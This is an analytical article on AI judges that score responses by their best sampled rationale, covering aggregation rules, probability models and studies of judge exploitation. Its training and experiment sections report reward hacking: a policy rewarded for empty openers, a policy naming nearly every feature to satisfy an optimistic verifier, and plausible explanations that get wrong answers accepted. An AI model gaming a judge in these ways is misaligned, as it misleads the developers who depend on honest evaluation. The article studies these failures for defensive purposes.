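# AI judges that score a response by its best justification, and whether models learn to exploit them

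## How an AI judge reaches a score, and why one might keep the best justification

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's response. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, check answers to math problems, and provide the reward when training new models. Most judges write out some reasoning, called a rationale, before they give a score. The rationale varies from one run to the next, and the score can change with it. Anyone who runs a judge several times on the same response therefore needs a rule for combining the scores into one.

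An optimistic judge keeps the most favourable verdict, so a response gets a high score if just one sampled rationale supports it, even if all the others support a low one. A serious argument for this rule is that good work can be hard to recognise. The obvious worry is that a model trained on these scores might learn to write wrong answers that are easy to defend.

### From rationale to verdict

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical judge prompt, which gives the judge a question and a response and asks for a step-by-step analysis followed by a whole-number score from 1 to 10. A judge that only decides whether a response is correct usually answers yes or no and is called a verifier. A language model normally draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same prompt can produce quite different analyses.

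*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem that describes a line by x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t and asks for its slope and intercept. The candidate solution solves for t, substitutes, and gets a slope of 3/2 and an intercept of −23/2. The intercept should be −13. The mistake is in the last simplification, and a verifier can find it only by redoing the subtraction. In one rationale, the verifier did so, found −13 and answered "No". Yet the probability of "Yes", averaged over the sampled rationales (32 by default), was 0.438, so many of the others probably leaned towards "Yes". One of those might have accepted the answer because the method was standard and the substitution and slope were right.

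On another problem, about the cost of streaming subscriptions, the verifier gave a wrong solution an average score of 0.0015 across 32 rationales, so none of them can have put the probability of "Yes" above about 0.05. The two wrong solutions therefore differ in acceptance propensity, written q, which is the probability that one freshly sampled rationale leads the judge to accept the response. The first is a defensible wrong response, meaning that some plausible rationale gets it accepted. The second has an error that this verifier reliably catches.

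How often verdicts change on a rerun depends on the judge and the task. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of trials went against the majority verdict, and on 28% of the questions more than a fifth did. This was a stress test, since both answers were good by design and their order varied between trials. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, set the judges' temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, and still found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge. The flips were concentrated in certain items, and the rate was about 40% on items where the main judge's verdict ever changed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports mostly steady verdicts. Its judge assessed each of 774 agent transcripts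 eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. This test is the closest to the situation here, because the judge assessed one piece of work at a time instead of comparing two.

Some of the variation seems to come from the reasoning itself. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reran GPT-4.1 on 500 fixed comparisons. Between 17.7% and 21.2% of outcomes changed when the judge reasoned first, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only a label. The label-only prompts also omitted other instructions and produced far more ties, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the rationale made judges less consistent, though it used different measures, such as whether the answer with the higher individual score also wins a head-to-head comparison.

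*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) offers a plausible mechanism, which is that once a judge has written one line of reasoning, its score follows that reasoning and the spread of possible scores narrows. For GPT-4o scoring single responses on one benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that is right, much of the judge's uncertainty moves into the choice of rationale, so a single run cannot reveal it.

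### Four ways to combine verdicts

Let y be a response, z₁, …, zₖ be k sampled rationales, and v(y, zᵢ) be the verdict that follows rationale zᵢ. The verdict is either binary, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, or a graded score.

- The optimistic rule (max) gives the score max{v(y, z₁), …, v(y, zₖ)}. With yes/no verdicts, one acceptance is enough.
- The mean rule gives the score [v(y, z₁) + … + v(y, zₖ)] / k. Majority vote is its yes/no form.
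- The pessimistic rule (min) gives the score min{v(y, z₁), …, v(y, zₖ)}. One rejection is enough to reject.
- Adversarial aggregation gives the score v(y, c), where c is a case against the response, written by an opponent model that earns its reward by winning. The judge reads c and then decides.

If four rationales end in yes, no, no and no, the first three rules give scores of 1, 0.25 and 0. Adversarial aggregation instead assigns the search for objections to a party with an incentive to find them, and does not use that list of answers.

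Averaging is common. Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, have a judge generate new principles for each critique and then add up the scores, because they treat each set of principles as one perspective on the response. Someone who favors keeping the best justification would answer that one correct perspective is enough.

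### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the judge's score becomes the training signal. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the judge scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a YES from the judge earns a reward of 1 and a NO earns 0. Under the optimistic rule, the policy would earn the 1 if any of the k rationales ended in YES.

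Training rewards the policy only for its score. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. In one of Zhao and colleagues' training runs, the policy collapsed into writing openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no working after them. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, kept rewarding these responses even though it had the reference answer.

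That run used an ordinary judge, without a maximum over rationales. No published study seems to have trained a policy on a maximum over the judge's own rationales, so arguments for or against doing so have to rely on theory and on similar experiments like this one. The collapse does show that a policy can find a judge's false positives without anyone pointing them out.

### The case for optimism

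AI judges reject a lot of good work. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 888 machine-written proofs that mathematicians had already graded. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 of the valid proofs, about one in five. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, treating conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as real errors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a related failure. Models often abandon one approach before finding a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument, but the automatic grader also counted the abandoned attempts and gave near-zero marks to work that ended in a complete proof.

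A judge can wrongly reject a correct solution because it is unusual. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a warning in its grading prompt that the reference solution is not necessarily the only valid one. Wrongful rejection also harms training, because the policy gets no reward for a correct answer. *TinyV* (2025) reports that a verifier designed to reduce such rejections led to better final performance and faster learning on mathematical tasks.

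These cases rely on the fact that one valid proof settles a question, however many other attempts fail. Suppose a judge writes ten rationales about an unconventional solution, and only the tenth identifies why it works. The nine failures are weak evidence against the solution, while the tenth rationale is conclusive if its reasoning holds. Averaging the scores would let the nine failures outweigh the tenth rationale. Keeping the highest score avoids this, so a policy trained on it would still get credit for being original.

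The same logic can also favour the opposite rule. A written proof is valid only if every step holds, so one genuine error is conclusive. Kong and colleagues reason that only some verification passes may spot the critical flaw, so their pipeline accepts a proof only when all eight passes accept it. The choice of rule depends largely on whether a short, checkable demonstration would prove the claim or refute it. A single factor proves that a large number is composite, even after a thousand failed searches for factors. But if the claim is that a ten-page argument contains no gap, the short demonstration is to point out a gap, which refutes the claim.

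### Completeness and soundness

Theoretical computer science specifies precisely when one accepted argument should be enough. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. In the standard setting, described in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier is a randomised algorithm with limited running time. The system is complete if every true claim has an argument that the verifier accepts, and sound if the verifier accepts no argument for a false claim. In practice, both properties hold up to a small probability of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines a soundness error as accepting a false claim, even when the prover chooses its strategy adversarially.

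In the notation for judges, the ideal versions read as follows:

- Completeness: if y is correct, then v(y, z) = 1 for at least one rationale z.
- Soundness: if y is wrong, then v(y, z) = 0 for every rationale z.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) states soundness for a model verifier in the same absolute form, but there z is the solution under review rather than the judge's own reasoning.

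When both conditions hold, the maximum over all possible rationales equals the truth. With a finite sample, the only possible mistake is to miss the good rationale, and each extra sample makes that less likely, so optimism is the right rule. Without soundness, each extra sample is also another chance to accept a wrong response.

A language-model judge does not have soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory assumes a verifier that executes every check exactly. A language-model judge can skip a check in its rationale, or get one wrong and continue. The optimistic rule also provides no independent checker, because the same model writes the favourable argument and rules on it.

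*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* describes six families of protocols, each with a soundness error below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. By contrast, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, roughly one in four, in Kong and colleagues' test.

The errors also follow a pattern. In a small check of a proof verifier, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) found ten wrongly accepted solutions that left out an important step. Most of them used a technique that could plausibly have led to a correct proof. A defensible wrong response would look roughly like this.

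In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) built a question-and-answer protocol modeled on interactive proofs, though they say that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over. Their verifier challenges the most suspicious part of an argument and the prover defends it. This resembles adversarial aggregation, except that neither is rewarded for winning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, one weak pairing of prover and verifier produced an inverted result, in which answers the verifier accepted without revision were less likely to be right than answers overall (15.2% against 20.1%).

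Better training might help, but *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a verifier can be accurate on typical chains of reasoning and still fail when somebody keeps revising a chain until it passes. The paper therefore defines a stronger soundness goal, which is that on most problems the verifier should accept no faulty chain.

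If the verifier only has to recognise a short list of approved solutions to each problem, the number of training examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers. If it must accept most of a large set of correct solutions after seeing only random correct examples, the number it needs can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers. Unusual but valid solutions fall under the second case, which is a problem for the optimistic view.

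### Three maxima that are easy to confuse

The optimistic rule keeps the response fixed and takes the highest score across the judge's rationales for it. In best-of-N, the policy instead writes N responses, and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. Pass@k measures ability by counting a problem as solved if at least one of k responses is correct according to a trusted check, such as an answer key.

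| | What varies | What decides | How a wrong response gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic rule | The judge's rationale | The judge | One rationale defends it |
| Best-of-N | The response | The judge | It outscores the other responses |
| Pass@k | The response | A trusted check | It does not, if the check is right |

High pass@k should not be taken as a reason for optimism about judges, though it sometimes is. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out that repetition makes a correct answer likely to appear but does not identify which answer is correct. A judge has to do that, and it has its own false-positive rate. Best-of-N with an optimistic judge also takes a maximum over both responses and rationales.

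### Optimism by habit

Many people use the optimistic rule without deliberately choosing it. They are taking a maximum when they re-run a judge until it passes a response, consult a second judge only after the first rejects it, or try several judging prompts and keep the one that passes it. Any procedure that rechecks rejections but not acceptances has this effect.

Sedoc and colleagues' retry option is similar. It allows several attempts, up to six in one configuration, and marks an answer as high-confidence if the verifier accepts any attempt without revision. They also suggest restarting until the verifier accepts, but note that the verdict would then be "optimistic as a calibration estimate". A new attempt can change the answer as well as the argument, so retrying combines the optimistic rule with best-of-N.

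*Vibe Building* (2026) shows how often such a loop can accept a failure. In its system for structural engineering, a language model repairs a design until a check passes it. When the check was a language-model judge without access to simulator output, the system claimed success on 49.44% of tasks but achieved it on only 20.56%, so 58.43% of its acceptances were false. A stronger judge reduced that share only slightly, to 56.94%. The design changes between verdicts, so the experiment is closer to best-of-N than to repeated judging of one response, but both this system and a loop that rejudges one response stop at the first "pass".

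## What probability theory predicts for the maximum, the mean and the minimum

The acceptance propensity q of a response is enough to work out the score that each rule gives it on average. Suppose the judge writes k rationales, and each one ends in acceptance with probability q, independently of the others. All k reject with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, and the optimistic rule rejects only when that happens. So:

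- The optimistic rule accepts with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.
- The mean rule gives an average score of q, whatever k is.
- The pessimistic rule accepts with probability qᵏ.

Here are the results for eight rationales and four invented responses.

| Response | q | Optimistic | Mean | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear correct answer | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Unusual correct answer | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.00007 |
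| Defensible wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.00007 |
| Absurd answer | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 | about 0 |

The two middle rows are identical because the rules use only the verdicts, and the two responses get each verdict at the same rate. No way of combining the verdicts can therefore distinguish them. The optimistic rule accepts the unusual correct answer, as its supporters hope, but it accepts the defensible wrong one just as often.

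The optimistic rule also shrinks the penalty for a defensible wrong answer, which scores about 0.06 less than the clear correct one, compared with 0.6 less under the mean rule. The absurd answer still does badly, although it would pass about half the time with 35 rationales.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a false answer has a one in four chance of passing each of three checks. Accepting the answer after any pass lets it through with probability 37/64, or 58%, while a majority vote lets it through with probability 5/32, or 16%. Lu also proves that a majority of N independent runs has an error of at most e^(−N/18), provided that every answer's acceptance probability is either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. That error is measured against the judge's own typical verdict, so the guarantee helps only if the typical verdict is right.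 The judge typically rejects the unusual correct answer, so voting makes the result worse. A majority of nine accepts that answer 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single verdict.

When verdicts are yes or no, the optimistic rule, majority vote and the pessimistic rule differ only in how many acceptances they require. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that changing this number trades one kind of error for the other without making the judge better at telling good work from bad.

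All three formulas increase with q, so on average the rules rank responses in the same order, but they space the scores differently. If a policy raises q from 0.02 to 0.12, its average score rises from 0.15 to 0.64 under the optimistic rule, with no measurable gain under the pessimistic rule. If it raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, its average score rises from 0.17 to 0.43 under the pessimistic rule, with almost no gain under the optimistic rule. So the optimistic rule mostly rewards a policy for making bad answers slightly defensible, whereas the pessimistic rule mostly rewards it for making good answers hard to fault.

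### When some wrong answers fool the judge more than others

The table treats q as known. A developer usually knows only the overall acceptance rates, and very different populations of responses can have the same average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, models this by giving each response its own q, drawn from one distribution for correct responses and another for wrong ones. Verdicts on a response are independent once its q is fixed, but they are correlated across the population because an answer that fools the judge once will probably fool it again.

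Let p be the share of responses that are correct. Let Tₖ and Fₖ be the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong responses after combining k verdicts. The share of accepted responses that are correct is then

pTₖ / [pTₖ + (1 − p)Fₖ].

Iyengar calls this the precision ceiling. A system that generates many candidates and submits a random accepted one cannot beat it, however many candidates it generates. Compared with a single verdict, k verdicts lower the ceiling exactly when

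Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when the extra verdicts multiply wrongful acceptances by more than they multiply rightful ones. A rise in the false-positive rate is not enough by itself.

Iyengar states the condition for majority votes, but the argument depends only on the two acceptance rates, so it applies to the other rules too. For the optimistic rule, each rate is 1 − E[(1 − q)ᵏ], where E is the average over correct responses for one rate and over wrong responses for the other. For the pessimistic rule, each rate is E[qᵏ].

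Two of Iyengar's examples show how much the results depend on the population. In both, 40% of answers are correct, and among the wrong answers, 60% have q = 0.75 and the rest have q = 0.05. In the "steady" example, the judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the other 10%. In the "wavering" example, every correct answer has q = 0.6. The first two columns of results below are Iyengar's, and the other two are calculated from the formulas above.

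| Share of accepted answers that are correct | One verdict | Majority of very many | Optimistic, k = 8 | Pessimistic, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady on correct answers | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Wavering on correct answers | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Pessimism works very well in the steady example but very badly in the wavering one, where the judge is almost never unanimous about a correct answer. Optimism is slightly better than a single verdict in the wavering example, but with enough rationales the judge accepts everything and the share falls to 0.40, its value before any judging.

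Iyengar also measured these rates on real verdicts, treating each call as a random draw from eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, going from one call to a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 0.507 to 0.534 and of correct answers from 0.931 to 0.955. Acceptance of wrong answers grew by the larger factor, so the condition held, but the average ceiling per problem hardly changed. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the average ceiling from 0.569 to 0.638.

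A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. The optimistic rule would almost certainly accept each of these, because it needs only one acceptance in nine random calls. The other wrong answers must also pass fairly often, since the average acceptance rate for wrong answers is 0.507. Together these figures imply that the optimistic rule would accept at least about 61% of wrong answers, about 1.2 times the rate for a single call. Its acceptance of correct answers could grow by a factor of at most 1.07, so precision would fall. The pessimistic rule would accept at most about 34% of wrong answers and at least 52% of correct ones.

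These calculations are about different judges, which probably disagree more than repeated rationales from one judge do. The optimistic rule might therefore have less effect with one judge.

### Correlation weakens both extremes

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, uses a similar model to analyze the pessimistic rule in more detail. In the main example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If every wrong answer had q = 0.3, eight checks would let through about 0.007% of them. With the correlation, they let through about 2.5%. The wrong answers that survive the early checks are those this judge is more likely to accept, so later checks catch a smaller share of them. If the judge always accepts some wrong answers, adding more checks will not remove them.

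Replacing q with 1 − q in Han's formulas gives the optimistic rule. With eight rationales, this rule accepts 73% of wrong answers in the same population, compared with 94% if every wrong answer had q = 0.3. Correlation therefore makes the optimistic rule less harmful, and the pessimistic rule less protective, than the simple table suggests.

Han also describes a population in which half the answers are correct and the judge accepts 67% of the correct ones on average. A single verdict gives a precision of 0.69. Requiring unanimous acceptance raises precision to a peak of 0.79 at five checks, but it falls to 0.62 at twenty because by then the rule is rejecting correct answers faster than the remaining wrong ones. The optimistic rule gives a precision of 0.58 with eight rationales and approaches 0.50 as the number of rationales grows.

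The choice of rule affects a score only when the eight verdicts are not unanimous. The repeated verdicts in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* were mostly unanimous, and Ayyagari found that all ten runs agreed on 80% of 50 pilot items. With judges like these, switching rules would change few scores, at least before any training.

Unanimous rejection doesn't prove that q is zero, though. An answer with q = 0.08 has about an even chance of failing eight times in a row, yet the optimistic rule would almost certainly accept it after a hundred rationales. Han makes the equivalent point about answers that always seem to pass, noting that a few verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation but not the number of answers with q at the very extreme.

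### Numerical scores: the maximum rewards spread

When a judge gives marks out of ten, the maximum depends on how much the marks vary as well as on how high they are. Suppose a response's marks follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of k marks is then, on average,

μ + σmₖ,

where mₖ is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.42 for eight and 2.34 for sixty-four. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the classical result that it approaches √(2 log k) from below as k grows. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a proof that σ√(2 log k) is an upper limit even when the draws depend on one another, so correlated rationales cannot push the inflation past it.

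Suppose a solid answer's marks average 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an erratic answer's marks average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The mean rule ranks the solid answer higher. With eight rationales, the optimistic rule gives the solid answer 7.7 on average and the erratic one 8.1. The erratic answer moves ahead once there are four rationales. With eight, the pessimistic rule gives 6.3 and 3.9, because spread lowers the score under this rule by as much as it raises it under the optimistic rule. With numerical marks, unlike yes/no verdicts, the choice of rule can change which response ranks first.

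*Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the same inflation for a group of evaluators who judge one item and keep the highest judgment. Economists call it the winner's curse, because the winning bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the most. In a group of ten with one perfect evaluator, the perfect judgment is the highest only if the other nine evaluators all judge too low, which happens about one time in 500.

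This weakens the argument that one correct perspective is enough. The optimistic rule selects the rationale that gives the highest mark, which may not be the correct one. It would choose well if rationales sometimes omitted real merits but never included false ones, because no mark could then exceed the response's true quality, which is the soundness condition in numerical form.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a related result for best-of-N, where the judge scores many responses once each. The proof assumes that the noise in the scores is normal and that its size depends on the true quality of the response. As N grows, the quality of the selected response approaches whichever level has the noisiest scores. If bad responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-N can do worse than picking at random.

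### One formula for all three rules

The three rules are points on a continuous scale. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an effective score for a response whose reward r is uncertain:

r̃ = ±β log E[exp(±r/β)].

E averages over the possible rewards for that response, and β is a positive number. The plus signs give an optimistic score and the minus signs a pessimistic one. In the optimistic version, the exponential makes high rewards count for more in the average, and the logarithm then returns the result to the original scale. A smaller β strengthens this effect.

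As β grows without limit, both versions become the mean. As β approaches zero, the pessimistic version becomes the minimum and the optimistic version becomes the maximum. For a yes/no verdict with q = 0.3, the optimistic score is 0.42 at β = 1, 0.76 at β = 0.2 and 0.88 at β = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as β approaches zero. At the same three values of β, the pessimistic score is 0.21, 0.07 and 0.04.

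If the rewards are normally distributed, the formula simplifies to

r̃ = μ ± σ²/2β.

Here the bonus for spread depends on the variance, whereas for the best of k marks it is proportional to the standard deviation. The two bonuses are equal when β = σ/(2mₖ), which is about 0.35σ for eight rationales. The simplified version is unreliable when β is small. Hahami and colleagues show that its pessimistic form can fall below the lowest reward in the sample, and by symmetry its optimistic form can rise above the highest.

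The pessimistic version comes from imagining an adversary who can replace the judge's distribution of rewards with a worse one but is penalized for moving away from the original. The optimistic version comes from treating high reward as something to be inferred and averaging over the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues write about disagreement among reward models, which are trained to output a score directly, and they report no experiments. The algebra requires only a distribution of scores, so it also applies to the scores that follow different rationales.

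### What a trained policy should do

Developers usually penalise a policy for drifting from its starting point, the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues use β for the strength of this penalty as well. The policy that best balances score against penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(score/β). Small differences in score can therefore produce large differences in behaviour.

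Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy usually fails a certain kind of problem. Training with the scores from the table of four responses then produces the following mix.

| Response | Before training | Optimistic | Mean | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear correct answer | 5% | 17% | 98% | 80% |
| Unusual correct answer | 5% | 9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Defensible wrong answer | 40% | 74% | 2% | 9% |
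| Absurd answer | 50% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 11% |

Under the optimistic rule, the judge's average score rises from 0.55 to 0.95. The share of correct answers also rises, from 10% to 26%, but most of the gain in score comes from replacing absurd answers with defensible wrong ones. The mean rule almost eliminates both kinds of wrong answer. A softer optimistic rule, which uses the formula above with the same β, still leaves 63% of answers defensible but wrong.

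The mean rule does so well here because the policy can already write some clear correct answers. It gives little protection on the hardest problems, where the policy writes none. If absurd answers replace the 5% that are clear and correct, defensible wrong answers reach 89% under the optimistic rule and 83% under the mean rule. The pessimistic rule leaves them at 40%, because every score is close to zero and training barely changes the policy.

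Training a policy on an optimistic judge should therefore quickly eliminate absurd answers but do little to discourage defensible wrong ones. The effect should be largest on problems where the policy could write a clearly correct answer but more often writes a plausible wrong one. With numerical scores, the policy should also drift towards responses whose scores vary more between the judge's rationales.

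### What could break the prediction

The calculation assumes that training reaches the best possible policy. Real training uses a few sampled responses at a time, and many algorithms learn only from differences in score within a group of responses to the same prompt. Under the optimistic rule, those differences often disappear. In a group of eight defensible wrong answers, each judged with eight rationales, all eight answers pass 62% of the time, and the algorithm then learns nothing from the group. With a single verdict for each answer, all eight verdicts agree only 6% of the time. Training on the optimistic rule might stall before the policy changes much.

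*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest training test of these ideas. It calls a verifier optimistic if its scores are above the true reward on average, which is different from keeping the best of several rationales. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by naming the features that mattered. A program could list every minimal set of features sufficient to determine the decision, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation. They trained the policy against several flawed verifiers and tracked the true score throughout.

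One optimistic verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so the policy learned to name nearly every feature. In one run it went from naming six features to naming 7.5 on average, and in another from about five to 8.6. By the end of the first run, the verifier was giving a score of 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87 on average.

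The team also measured each verifier's selection error, or how often it preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. When the same amount of selection error reached the training updates, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). A replication found a ratio of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). The finding that optimistic verifiers do more damage seems fairly solid, but the size of the difference is still uncertain.

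Verifiers that gave the wrong scores but mostly the right ranking did little or no harm. The optimistic rule also preserves the average ranking when verdicts are yes/no, but this doesn't show that it is harmless, because actual scores come from finite samples and ties are common. For the clear correct answer and the defensible wrong one in the table, the selection error is 0.20 with a single verdict and 0.003 with the mean of eight. The optimistic and pessimistic rules discard most of the information in the eight verdicts. The error is 0.47 with the optimistic rule, almost a coin flip, because both answers usually score 1, and 0.28 with the pessimistic rule, because both often score 0.

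Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Its selection error was 0.504, close to a coin flip. Nearly every response soon earned full marks, and 137 of the 150 training steps produced no learning signal. True quality fell from 0.731 to 0.714. In a replication, one such run lost as much quality as a run with a hacked verifier, while its reported score stayed near the maximum. An optimistic judge could plausibly stall training in the same way.

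The policy must also be capable of exploiting the judge. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the optimistic verifier did clear damage when they started one model from a stronger checkpoint, but not when they started it from a weaker one. A policy that cannot write convincing wrong answers cannot drift towards them, and if correct answers are easier to write, optimism could even help.

The remaining weak point is q, because training could change it. If the judge's verdicts barely vary, all three rules give nearly the same scores, so the choice between them hardly matters. But the optimistic rule gives its largest rewards for raising q slightly above zero, so a policy could learn to write responses on which the verdicts vary. The judge might therefore be less stable on the responses that training produces than on ordinary ones.

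### Why optimism works in exploration

Optimism is an accepted strategy elsewhere in machine learning. A system that must learn which actions are good can do well by acting as though uncertain options were better than it currently estimates. It either finds a valuable option or learns from the result that the option is worse than it assumed, and stops choosing it.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version for language models. In each round, the current policy and the previous one each write a response, and new feedback shows which is better. The algorithm refits its reward estimate to all the feedback so far, adds a bonus that is larger where the data leave more room for disagreement, and updates the policy to suit this optimistic estimate. If the true reward function is among the candidates the algorithm considers, the total shortfall compared with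 the best policy grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

This guarantee depends on new feedback. An overrated response is selected for comparison, does worse than expected, and has both its estimate and its bonus lowered as a result.

A frozen judge has no such correction step. More rationales show what else the judge might generate about an answer but provide no new evidence about whether the answer is correct. If a defensible wrong answer passes 94% of the time at the start of training, it will still pass 94% of the time after the policy has produced it ten thousand times. To restore the correction, a developer would have to send some accepted answers to a more reliable checker and update the judge with the results.

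## Controlled experiments on whether a plausible explanation can rescue a wrong answer

Scoring a response by its best justification is dangerous only if wrong answers have explanations that lead the judge to accept them. Researchers can test this by keeping an answer fixed, changing only its explanation, and checking whether the verdict changes.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind. Its benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. For the 180 questions in the main set, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. They chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct",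 and either of the two "correct" verdicts counted as acceptance.

The judges saw each answer alone and with these kinds of explanation:

- a plain justification, for which GPT-5.4 mini simply had to explain why this was the answer
- the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote while producing the answer
- persuasive rewrites of that reasoning, using 41 techniques in two versions each, which makes 82 per answer
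- generic text that would suit almost any image (a control)
- reasoning about a different question from the same domain (a control)

One plain justification, about a chart of GDP per capita, is that Pakistan's line is lowest at the right-hand end and Ethiopia's is just above it, so Ethiopia is second lowest. A persuasive version makes the same points but adds that everyone would agree with this reading of the chart.

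| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Adding a plausible explanation lowered judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding an explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time and to call it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. Any change to a prompt can alter some verdicts, but adding generic text instead produced corresponding rates of only 10% and 7%. Under the optimistic rule, a policy has the most to gain on answers that the judge would otherwise confidently reject.

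The controls suggest that an explanation has to support the particular answer. Generic text made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning about another question made all 14 judges much stricter. Persuasive rhetoric added nothing on average. Explanations built on threats had the most rhetoric and information-dense ones the least, yet they lowered rejection by similar amounts (15.2 and 14.4 points). However, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that phrases such as appeals to authority raised judges' scores for wrong maths solutions by up to 8%. Even so, JUPE's results suggest that a policy wouldn't need to discover such phrases, because an ordinary justification works just as well.

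Knowing the correct answer helps a judge a lot, but it doesn't fully protect the judge from persuasive explanations. Because the judges could answer only 52% of the main set's questions themselves, Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations still made them reject the wrong answers less often, 77% of the time instead of 84%.

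### More willing to accept, but no better at telling right from wrong

Explanations also made judges reject correct answers about half as often, the benefit that supporters of the optimistic rule hope for. The explanations might help judges recognise good answers, or they might make judges more lenient towards all answers.

Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It models a judge as comparing the strength of the evidence for an answer with a cutoff, and accepting the answer if the evidence is strong enough. Discriminability, written d′, measures how far apart the evidence for correct and wrong answers is. The criterion, written c, measures how high the cutoff is. If W and C are the shares of wrong and correct answers that the judge rejects, then

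d′ = z(W) − z(C) and c = ½[z(W) + z(C)],

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A judge that merely becomes more lenient has a lower c and the same d′.

On average, c fell by 0.39 to 0.45 depending on the type of explanation, and it fell for 12 of the 14 judges. The average change in d′ was between +0.04 and +0.09, which is not clearly different from zero. The intervals for d′ extend as low as −0.16 and as high as +0.31, and the average rejection rates imply a starting d′ of only about 0.54, so a useful improvement is still possible, but the change in leniency is much clearer.

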